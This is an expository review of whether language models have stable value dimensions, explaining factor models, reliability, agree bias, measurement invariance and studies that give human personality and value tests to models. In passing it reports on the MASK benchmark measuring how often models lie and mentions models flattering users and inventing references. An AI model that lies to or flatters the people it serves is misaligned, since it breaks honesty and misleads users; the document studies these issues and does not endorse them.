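# Do language models have stable value dimensions or only item-specific responses?

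## What a value dimension is and what would count against one

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it first on a large body of writing and then, during post-training, on examples and feedback that shape how it responds to users. Because the model can answer questions in ordinary language, researchers can give it psychological tests written for people, moral dilemmas, and choices between pairs of outcomes. They add up the answers and report, for example, that a model scores high on honesty or low on conformity. Safety evaluations use these scores, as do studies that substitute models for human participants.

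Giving a model a value score assumes that models have more or less of some hidden quantity, called a value dimension, and that this quantity explains why their answers to many different questions vary together. If no such quantity exists, the score is an average of unrelated reactions to particular questions. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call the hidden quantity a latent variable and each question, statement or scenario an item.

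Suppose a model gives the highest rating to the statement that honesty matters in a friendship. It then gets a scenario from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), in which someone's close friend has spent months on a creative project and asks for an honest opinion. The person finds the work mediocre but calls it excellent, and the model rates the lie as acceptable.

Averaging the two answers makes the model look moderately honest. The same average could come from a model that is moderately committed to honesty in every situation, or from one that fully endorses honesty in the abstract but abandons it whenever a friend's feelings are at stake. The average describes the first model fairly, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict what the second would tell a friend with a bad business plan. The two answers also don't necessarily contradict each other, since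 plenty of people hold both views.

An average can be computed from any set of responses, whether or not they are related. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, also measures how much they value honesty. It fits a utility to each of many outcomes, a number chosen so that differences between utilities predict which outcome a model prefers. It then subtracts the average utility of dishonest outcomes from that of honest ones. The dishonest outcomes include lying to a friend about a missed birthday party and lying unprompted to protect an employer's reputation. Models with a larger difference lied less often. This correlation was moderate and makes the score useful, but it doesn't show whether a model's preferences about those two lies are related.

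Psychologists faced this problem with people long before it arose for language models. Following the lexical hypothesis, which *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) summarises, they collected a language's trait words, had many people rated on them and looked for the dimensions that emerged. The best-known result is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A rival system, HEXACO, has six dimensions, including one for honesty and humility.

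The usual starting point for values is the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) reported tests in 20 countries. Schwartz arranged ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power, around a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. He counted honesty as part of benevolence rather than as one of the ten, so even in people, the dimension an honesty item belongs to depends on the classification system.

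### The one-factor model

The simplest statement of what a dimension does is the one-factor model:

answer = item mean + loading × position on the dimension + remainder

The item mean is the average answer to that item across respondents. Each respondent has a position on the dimension, and each item has a loading, which measures how strongly the item depends on the dimension. If all scores are standardised, the loading is the correlation between the item and the dimension, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the dimension explains. An item with a loading of 0.7 therefore shares 49% of its variance with other items, and the other 51% is not shared. Two such items correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

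Under the latent-variable model, answers to different items should be statistically independent once a respondent's position on the dimension is fixed. Data can contradict this condition, called local independence. Factor analysis uses the observed correlations to find loadings that would satisfy it, and item response models do the same for categorical answers.

Three items barely test whether a single dimension explains the answers, because three loadings can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings to explain them. If one dimension explains all six, the correlation between items 1 and 2 times the correlation between items 3 and 4 must equal the product for any other way of pairing the four items, because every such product multiplies the same four loadings. Suppose two items are about honesty towards strangers and two are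 about honesty towards friends, with correlations of 0.6 within each pair and 0.1 between items from different pairs. One product is then 0.36 and the other two are 0.01. A single honesty dimension cannot produce that pattern, even if each language model answers consistently.

The 51% left over in the first example is part item-specific response and part noise. Item-specific response is a reaction to this item alone, such as a fixed leniency about praising friends' work, while noise varies each time the item is asked. Separating the two requires asking the item more than once. If every respondent answers it twice and the two rounds correlate at 0.90, then 90% of the variance is repeatable. The dimension accounts for 49 points of that and item-specific response for the other 41, and the remaining 10% is noise. Averaging ten runs would reduce the noise to a tenth of its size but leave the item-specific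 part unchanged, so a steadier answer is not evidence for a dimension.

Separating a true score from error is easier with a language model than with a person. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, point out that a single sitting of a test cannot separate the two without further assumptions. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as their average over endless sittings, with no memory of the earlier ones. Nobody can run that experiment on people, but a model that starts each conversation afresh comes close to meeting the no-memory condition.

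The item-specific part of an answer can be large and durable. Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, removed from each questionnaire item everything it shared with broader personality traits and correlated what remained with the same person's answer two years later. The median correlation was 0.39, or 0.94 after correction for the unreliability of single answers.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten language models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality and arousal, five times each. Consensus among the models explained 32.1% of the variance. Another 16.9%, on average, came from a model repeatedly rating particular words differently from the consensus, after accounting for its general tendency to rate high or low. The 16.9% is an upper limit on item-specific response, because it would also include the effect of any dimension that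 led a model to treat whole families of words alike.

### Stability and dimensionality

A model can answer the same question the same way each time without its answers to different questions sharing a dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a similar distinction that John Doris makes about human character. He uses "stability" to mean behaving the same way over repeated trials of a similar situation, and "consistency" to mean doing so across the whole variety of situations where a trait is relevant. Doris accepted that people have stable "local" traits, such as temperance at home, but doubted that most people have temperance as a general trait.

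Applied to honesty items, the two questions give four combinations:

| | Honesty items vary together | Honesty items vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers recur on repetition** | A stable value dimension | A fixed set of separate verdicts |
| **Answers change on repetition** | A shifting state: strict on every item in one conversation, lenient on every item in the next | Noise |

A fixed set of separate verdicts can be mistaken for a value dimension. A model may allow white lies every time, condemn insider trading every time and report a colleague's error every time, with nothing linking the three. In an extreme case, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that five of 56 models gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality test, including items that assert opposite things.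 Those answers are perfectly predictable but carry no information about personality. A shifting state can lead to the reverse mistake, because the model looks unreliable although its answers share a dimension.

The degree to which responses vary together also differs. According to the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found in 1928 that children's honesty in any two situations correlated at only about 0.20, and sceptics have cited the figure against broad traits ever since. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, that correlation implies a loading of about 0.45, so general honesty explains only a fifth of the variance in each situation. Yet the total over 20 such situations would have a reliability of 0.83, because influences specific to each situation largely cancel out. The chapter reports the same effect in later studies. In one, college students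 recorded their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days, and averages from one half of the study correlated with those from the other half at 0.66 to 0.97.

Both sides of that dispute can be right about the number they cite. The total over 20 situations ranks children well, but it explains only about 17% of the variance in how they behave in a twenty-first. A score like that is good enough for comparing models on average, but not for predicting what a model will do in one particular job.

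### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variance in a score that would recur if the measurement were repeated, so it depends on what counts as a repetition. If researchers ask the same items again, item-specific responses recur and raise reliability. Those responses act like error and lower reliability when researchers ask new items on the same theme. A model's scores can therefore be very reliable across repeated runs even if the model has no value dimension.

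Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its name says. A reliable score may not be valid, since a total that reflects only a preference for high numbers will still stay consistent across repeated tests. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, distinguish predictive validity, as when a test score correlates with later job performance, from construct validity, the fit between the scores and a theory of the trait. They add a concern specific to this field, which is whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a person, and a test's record with humans cannot settle that.

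### Who or what the respondent is

Correlations among items require respondents who differ, and with language models it is not obvious what a respondent is.

Some researchers sample one model repeatedly. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports 20 samples per item at each setting of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and the answers barely changed. The authors conclude that runs of one model scatter around a single fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret things differently. When each item is sent in a fresh conversation, run 3 on one item and run 3 on another also share only a label, so the runs of a single model cannot reveal a dimension even if it has one. Pooling runs from several models does not solve this problem. The factor analysis in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior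 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has 375 observations, from 25 models with 15 runs each, but the repeated runs only make the estimate for each model more precise and do not add models.

Another approach assigns one model many roles. This produces a lot of variation, but among characters. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, and the choice of model explained 0.3%. Dimensions found this way may describe how a model associates traits in people, and may reveal little about how it answers without an assigned role.

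The respondents can also be many different models, in which case a factor describes how those models differ. If they are many conversations with one model in ordinary use, a factor describes what changes with the user and the task.

A factor from one of these populations need not exist in another. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues this about people. It cites simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each individual had a different factor structure, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals very well. The paper also gives the example of Einstein solving a number series. An account of how he does it will include perception, working memory and a sudden insight, but not intelligence, because that term describes how people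 differ.

The same thing could easily happen with language models. Suppose that, of ten developers, some invest heavily in post-training and others very little. Heavy post-training reduces both flattery and invented references, so the two are correlated across the ten models and a factor appears. Within any one model, however, they might depend on separate learned habits, and further training against flattery might not reduce invented references.

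Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes both differences between individuals and changes within each of them, and locally heterogeneous if individuals have structures of their own. A trait that never varies within an individual is locally irrelevant, because it distinguishes individuals but explains nothing within them. They thought it embarrassing that psychologists could not say which class most of their constructs fall into. Researchers can test this in a language model by varying its context and checking whether answers that correlate across models also change together within one model.

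### Cause, summary or artefact

The good fit of a one-factor model does not establish what the factor is. Borsboom and colleagues recall a demonstration that when people toss coins and each toss is scored as an answer, the data fit a standard item response model perfectly. Three positions remain open after a good fit, and they lead to different predictions.

On one view, the dimension is a state inside the model that causally affects every honesty answer. Changing that state should then move all the honesty items in proportion to their loadings, including items that weren't used to find the dimension. If an intervention changed the answer about the friend's project but not the answer to an equally loaded item about expense claims, that would count heavily against this view. Factors found across many models cannot by themselves establish such a cause. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued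 in 2015 that a latent variable must act within the individual if it is a cause at all. In the reply *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

A more modest view treats the dimension as a useful summary of how responses to different items vary together. The standard comparison is socio-economic status, which changes when someone gets a pay rise but isn't supposed to have produced the pay. The natural tool is the principal component, the weighted sum of items that captures as much of their variance as possible. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports one that covers 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires and matches none of the traits those questionnaires are named after. A summary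 should reappear with new models and new items, and it should help to forecast something, but it need not predict what happens when a developer retrains a model. A drawback that defenders of this view seldom mention is that if the dimension is just the score, every set of items defines its own dimension, and it makes no sense to say that a test got a model's honesty wrong.

Finally, the factor may be an artefact of the test. Items can vary together because some models lean towards the upper end of any scale, whatever the statement says. Reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait, can test for this. Respondents who score high on ordinary items should score low on reversed ones if the trait drives their answers, but high on both if the lean does. Meyer and colleagues ran this comparison on the Big Five. The correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69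 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 models. Values might turn out differently from personality, but many widely used questionnaires have few or no reverse-keyed items, so the comparison can't be run on them.

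## Human personality and value tests given to models

The dispute over whether human questionnaires work on language models took shape in 2023. Researchers who defend the tests check whether total scores are internally consistent, agree with other tests of the same trait, and correlate with the same things the trait does in people. Critics look at the correlations between single items, because those determine whether it makes sense to add the answers up. For models from 2023 and early 2024, the two kinds of evidence supported different conclusions. Those models are long out of date, and results from 2026 change some of these findings.

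### The case that the tests work

The most thorough defence came from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including GPT-4o in a later version of the paper. To get varied respondents, they told the model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of an animal-shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli. They combined these descriptions with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of laying out the answer scale, and counted each of the 1,250 combinations as one respondent.

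Every respondent answered 419 items from the IPIP-NEO (a 300-item Big Five test), the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related traits, moods and values. The team gave the model each item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

One measure of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between a test's items and with the number of items. PaLM 62B, a base model without instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks), had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. Flan-PaLM 62B, the instruction-tuned version, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. An alpha that high does not require strong correlations between items. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, and with that many items, an average correlation of 0.24 is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

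The team then checked validity in three ways. Convergent validity is the correlation between two tests of the same trait, such as extraversion on the IPIP-NEO and extraversion on the Big Five Inventory. Discriminant validity is the margin by which that correlation exceeds the correlations with different traits. The team required this margin to average at least 0.40. Criterion validity means that a model's scores relate to outside measures as people's scores do.

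| Model | Correlation with same trait on other test | Margin over different traits | Implied correlation with different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The last column is the convergent correlation minus the margin, and it ignores the sign of the correlations. Even in the two best models, a score for one trait correlated at about 0.4 with scores for the others, although the Big Five correlate only weakly in people. Some general influence, perhaps how well-adjusted the character sounds, may have moved all five scores together.

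The criterion tests included a measure of Schwartz's values. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness scores correlated with those three values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59.

A general tendency to agree cannot explain these results. Meyer and colleagues report that 40% to 60% of the IPIP-NEO's items for each trait are reverse-keyed. After rescoring, such a tendency pushes scores on ordinary and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, which lowers alpha.

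However, the respondents were characters played by the models. A model that has learned from human writing that outgoing people report good moods can answer both tests accordingly, and the scores will correlate as they do in people. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding produce the pattern. They also set trait levels with phrases built from words like "extremely" and "talkative". In 11 of 12 models, the correlation between the requested level and the measured score was about 0.80 or higher. Because a prompt can change the scores so easily, they seem to reflect skill at portrayal more than a settled disposition.

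The team examined factor structure only in an exploratory analysis, which they put in an appendix and described as outside the work's focus. Their finding of validity is therefore based on correlations between total scores. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), limits the claim to some models under specific prompting configurations. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to check how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

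### Agree bias and measurement invariance

Objections appeared the same year. In May, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that any self-assessment test should at least give the same result when the answer options are reordered. The more damaging criticism came from Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023). In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online, and found that the models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

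To measure this, they first rescored reverse-keyed items on the five-point scale by subtracting each answer from 6, so that a high number always meant more of the trait. They then computed:

agree bias = mean rescored answer on ordinary items − mean rescored answer on reverse-keyed items

Someone who answers by content should score about the same on ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so their bias should be near zero, as the human average was. A program that always answers "strongly agree" gets 5 on ordinary items and 1 on reverse-keyed ones, so its bias is 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5, a level that fewer than one person in 200 reaches. GPT-4, the best of the three models, had a bias of 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of people but within the normal human range, so the evidence of bias in its case was only suggestive.

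These figures help to explain measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the latent variable in the same way in two populations. Formally:

P(answer | position on the trait, population) = P(answer | position on the trait)

Given a respondent's position on a trait, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a language model should not help predict the answers. Suppose a model sits exactly at the midpoint of extraversion but has an agree bias of 1.5. Its answers will average 3.75 on both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and rescoring turns the reverse-keyed average into 2.25. The model would be classified as an extravert on a questionnaire of only ordinary items and as an introvert on one of only reverse-keyed items. On a balanced questionnaire it would score exactly 3, which is correct but hides the bias. A person at the same position with no bias would score 3 on all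 three questionnaires.

Psychometricians test invariance in steps. They first check that the same items group together in both populations (configural invariance), then that the loadings match (metric invariance), and then that the intercepts match (scalar invariance). An intercept is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the trait. A uniform tendency to agree shifts the intercepts. If the tendency shifts different items by different amounts, or varies between respondents, it can also distort the loadings and groupings.

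In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues examined how the items grouped by giving the three models the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory, with 100 brief personas as respondents. In some runs the model saw each item in a fresh conversation, and in others it saw all its earlier answers. When people take the BFI-2, a principal component analysis with five components gives five clean blocks of items, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the models showed those blocks in any setting. GPT-4 partly separated ordinary from reverse-keyed items, and the other two mostly did not.

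The team then used confirmatory factor analysis, which assigns items to factors in advance and measures how well that structure reproduces the observed correlations. On the comparative fit index (CFI), 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual pass mark. The figures below are for personas who saw their earlier answers.

| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
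| CFI, one factor per trait | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CFI, three sub-factors per trait | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as badly as people's. Allowing each trait three sub-factors, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, improved the fit for people almost to an acceptable level but made it much worse for GPT-4. Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst one-factor fit, so a researcher who computed only alpha would have judged its test results better than people's.

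Sühr and colleagues did not run the formal invariance test. That test compares loadings between groups in which the factor model already fits, and the factor model fitted none of the language models. Part of the misfit may come from the sample size, since 100 respondents are too few to estimate all 1,770 pairwise correlations among 60 items precisely. The results do not contradict those of Serapio-García's team, who used other models, a longer test and a different standard. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the IPIP-NEO might suit language models better, or that PaLM might be better at simulating varied people.

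*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites Dorner and colleagues (2023) for very similar results, including an agree bias of up to 1.5 points. Dorner is also an author of the Sühr paper, and the two citations probably refer to versions of the same study, so they should not count as independent replications.

### Average scores without a factor structure

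Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compare the two ways of reading a questionnaire. They gave 365 British adults a 60-item version of HEXACO and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. They ran the same items about 400 times on each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, without personas, so the runs differed only in temperature and chance. Each run contained the whole questionnaire, so its answers all came from one respondent.

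On average, all three models scored higher than people on agreeableness and openness. The two versions of GPT-4 scored lower than people on the dark traits, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage". A safety team that saw only these averages could reasonably have taken them as a warning about GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A common validity check would have seemed to support this, suggesting that the tests are valid for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Honest and humble people tend to score low on dark traits, and in the human sample these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. For GPT-4 they were weaker but also negative, between −0.22 and −0.24. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they were positive, at 0.40 or 0.41 for all four dark traits.

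Factor analysis supported neither part of that conclusion. The analysis excluded GPT-4 Turbo because it gave identical answers to some items in every run. For the other two models, the dark-trait items shared too little variance to justify looking for factors. The six-factor HEXACO structure fitted the human data only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, it produced impossible estimates, including correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4's answers, the estimation did not converge.

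When the researchers derived factors from the data instead of specifying them in advance, the leading factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, regardless of subject. A couple of small factors in GPT-4 contained related honesty or emotionality items, so the answers had some order. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and found no sensible structure at any of them.

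If the items behind "sadistic cruelty" do not measure one thing, GPT-3.5 Turbo's high score on it is not evidence of a general tendency toward cruelty. It isn't evidence of safety either, since a model could still give an alarming answer to a particular item, and that answer might matter in its own right.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Values offer a stricter test than personality, because Schwartz's theory predicts how every value should correlate with every other. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) used a 57-item questionnaire with three items for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's revised theory. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures. They compared the models with 53,472 people from 49 cultural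 groups.

The team turned each set of correlations into a map, placing strongly correlated values close together. The human map is roughly a circle. They rotated and shifted each language model's map to match the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching values. A sum of zero would mean the maps were identical.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map, across models and temperatures |
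|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A persona the model wrote itself | 0.22–0.58 |
| One stated value ("value anchoring") | 0.10–0.23 |

With the bare questionnaire, the models varied little from run to run and often answered inconsistently on items about the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, while people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for people close to you 18th, while people rank it first. Under most other combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values correlated with the human ranking above 0.8, even when the map of values was far from circular. A model's average ranking of values can therefore resemble the human ranking even when the correlations between the values are very different from those found in people.

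Value anchoring adds an instruction to answer as a person committed to one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues found that each model then scored the named value highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle somewhat lower and the values opposite it lowest. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the scores followed the smooth wave that the circle predicts. The prompt mentioned only one of the 19 values, so the pattern in the other 18 scores came from the model.

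The result shows that these models have learned how human values relate to each other, but it is weaker evidence that they have values of their own. The researchers chose anchors from all around the circle, which created the differences whose correlations they measured. At temperature zero, runs that share an anchor should be almost identical, so the 300 runs may represent only a few dozen distinct respondents.

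The surname results are harder to dismiss, because a name does not specify a value. Given only a title and surname, Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map, almost as close as with value anchoring. Gemini 1.0 Pro's distance with the same kind of prompt was at least 0.57. The cause of Gemma's result is unclear, but the model was still playing a person, and its distance was 0.82 with the bare questionnaire at the same temperature.

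In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave language models 143 items from the World Values Survey, an interview survey conducted in dozens of countries. He treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and computed the correlation between every pair of questions, then did the same for people in six countries. The gap between two of these correlation tables, which he calls the self-correlation distance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 for pairs of human populations, with the United States and Iran furthest apart. Between language models and people, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.1.

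Similar average answers again did not imply a small self-correlation distance. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's are, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, well above the distance between Americans and Iranians.

Libovický concludes that language models impose more rigid patterns than people do, and his measure of overall correlation strength supports this in most cases. It was about 1.66 for people and reached 3.33 for Qwen 2.5. But it was lower than in people for two of the eight combinations of model and prompt that he compared with American data. Rigidity is also only part of the difference between models and people. With reasoning, Llama 3's correlations were about as strong overall as human ones, at 1.70, but they linked different questions, and the distance was 1.29. All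 four models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about larger ones.

### Replies to the structural objection

Defenders of stable value dimensions can answer that a model which fails to reproduce human dimensions may still have its own. For instance, a language model might sort honesty questions by whether a user could be harmed, while people sort them by how close they are to the person deceived. The model's answers would then follow a consistent pattern even though they failed a test for human dimensions.

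Sühr and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that researchers look for traits specific to language models. The large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 50 models may be one. But if a model's answers follow their own dimensions, its scores on human tests are still mislabeled as agreeableness or benevolence.

Peereboom's team reported no meaningful latent structure in the models' answers. That conclusion depends on treating repeated runs of one model as a population. If a woman took a HEXACO test 400 times and forgot each sitting before the next, she would still have a personality, but the small variations in her answers would probably not reproduce the six factors that describe how people differ.

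Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that no test can be validated on a single individual, but argue that honesty and dark traits should still correlate in the direction theory predicts. This does not follow, because variation within one individual need not have the same structure as variation between individuals, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about people.

The same objection weakens the favourable results. The 1,250 respondents in the study by Serapio-García's team were prompts given to one model at a time, and so were the anchored personas in the study by Rozen's team. If runs of one model are the wrong sample for refuting a dimension, they are also wrong for establishing one. Role prompts can still show how accurately a model portrays different people, which is useful for simulating survey respondents.

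### Results from newer models

Meyer and colleagues avoided this difficulty in June 2026 by using 56 different models as the respondents, but the tests did no better. On the IPIP-NEO, a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

Among the 46 open models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones leaned only slightly less, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models leaned less than the open ones. Their lean matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

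Sühr's team had suggested that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and that training on those preferences teaches models to say yes. That does not explain why some of the models Meyer tested leaned towards disagreement.

Individual newer models also show little variation to analyse. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models, including GPT-5.4, with people on the 50-item Big Five test. The models' scores were generally higher than people's and more tightly bunched on every trait except extraversion, where the two overlapped most. The paper uses the human scores as a benchmark for comparing distributions and does not claim that the test measures the same traits in models and people.

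The best evidence that models can show human structure comes from role-play with more information about each role. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used digital twins, which are models prompted with data about a real person and told to answer as that person would. Given only demographic facts, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b grouped the items of the Big Five Inventory as people do. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so after the researchers removed one openness item. Qwen 3.5 Plus did so only after they removed more items, and it failed when the prompt contained the person's results from experiments on reasoning biases instead of demographic facts.

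The 2023 failure under role prompts is therefore not a permanent feature of language models. But the success is partial, because matching groups satisfy only the weakest form of invariance. Many of the removed items, including four for agreeableness in Qwen 3.5 Plus, were also reverse-keyed, and reverse-keyed items are the ones that reveal a tendency to agree.

Some researchers still call human tests valid on less evidence than this. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., December 2025) adapted the MMPI-2, a 567-item inventory that clinicians use to assess mental illness, and called it a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. The paper cited alphas around 0.8 and scores that moved in the expected direction when a prompt described a disorder. When the description was strong, the scores of large instruction-tuned models moved as expected at least 98% of the time.

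But any model that can follow instructions should agree with items about depression after reading that it takes a bleak view of its own prospects. More persuasively, Vasiliuk and colleagues used the MMPI-2's checks for careless or uniform answering. These flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and the team excluded it. Most tests given to language models have no such checks.

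### Tests made for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, that researchers should stop giving models tests designed for humans. They compare giving a model a personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

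Critics mainly object that no result of the usual study could count against its assumption that the model has a personality. The study compares a model's average scores with human averages, which lie near the middle of the scale. Researchers report a human-like personality if the averages match and a different personality if they don't. But a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle on a balanced test, so it could be reported as having a human-like personality.

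They illustrate the alternative, unequal loadings, with the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. This example is weak evidence about GPT-4. The runs came from one model, and 18 of the 60 items were left out because GPT-4 answered them identically every time. The analysis also labeled whichever component best matched open-mindedness with that name, even if none matched it well.

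Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. They want researchers to start with differences in how models behave, define traits that capture those differences, and test whether each trait causes the answers it is supposed to explain. Language models suit this work better than people in one respect, because researchers can change a model's training data, parameters or context and see whether its answers change as the theory predicts.

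Calibrating the new tests requires a representative sample of some population, but researchers have not settled whether that population should consist of models, runs or personas. If it consists of models, a simple count is misleading. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed about 4,500 models, but many descend from the same few pre-trained models and may share their quirks.

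## Factors found across many models and many conversations

If the categories in human questionnaires don't fit a model's answers, researchers can look for better categories in the answers themselves. They usually use exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a small number of latent variables that would account for the correlations between answers. Unlike confirmatory factor analysis, it doesn't assign items to factors in advance.

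### Exploratory factor analysis step by step

The researcher starts with a table with one row per respondent and one column per item, and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. For example, the four honesty items described earlier, two about strangers and two about friends, correlate at 0.6 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs.

The next decision is how many factors to keep. A table of correlations has as many eigenvalues as items. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one independent direction in the data, and the eigenvalues sum to the number of items. If four items were unrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1. The eigenvalues for the honesty items are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

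Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 can retain factors that reflect only chance, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in random data. To account for this, researchers use parallel analysis. They generate a few hundred tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. With 50 respondents, two factors from the honesty items would normally pass this test.

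A program then estimates loadings that reproduce the correlations as closely as possible. Two factors can reproduce the honesty correlations exactly, but more than one set of loadings does the job:

| Item | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, first item | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Strangers, second item | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
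| Friends, first item | 0.59 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Friends, second item | 0.59 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the products recovers the correlation between the items. For an item about strangers and an item about friends, both versions give 0.1, apart from rounding.

Moving from one version to another is called rotation. The unrotated loadings describe a general honesty plus a contrast between strangers and friends, while the rotated ones describe two nearly separate kinds of honesty. Both descriptions fit the correlations equally well. Researchers usually prefer the rotated version because each item then belongs mainly to one factor. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate.

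Finally, the researcher reads the items with the highest loadings and picks a name. Nothing in the mathematics checks that name.

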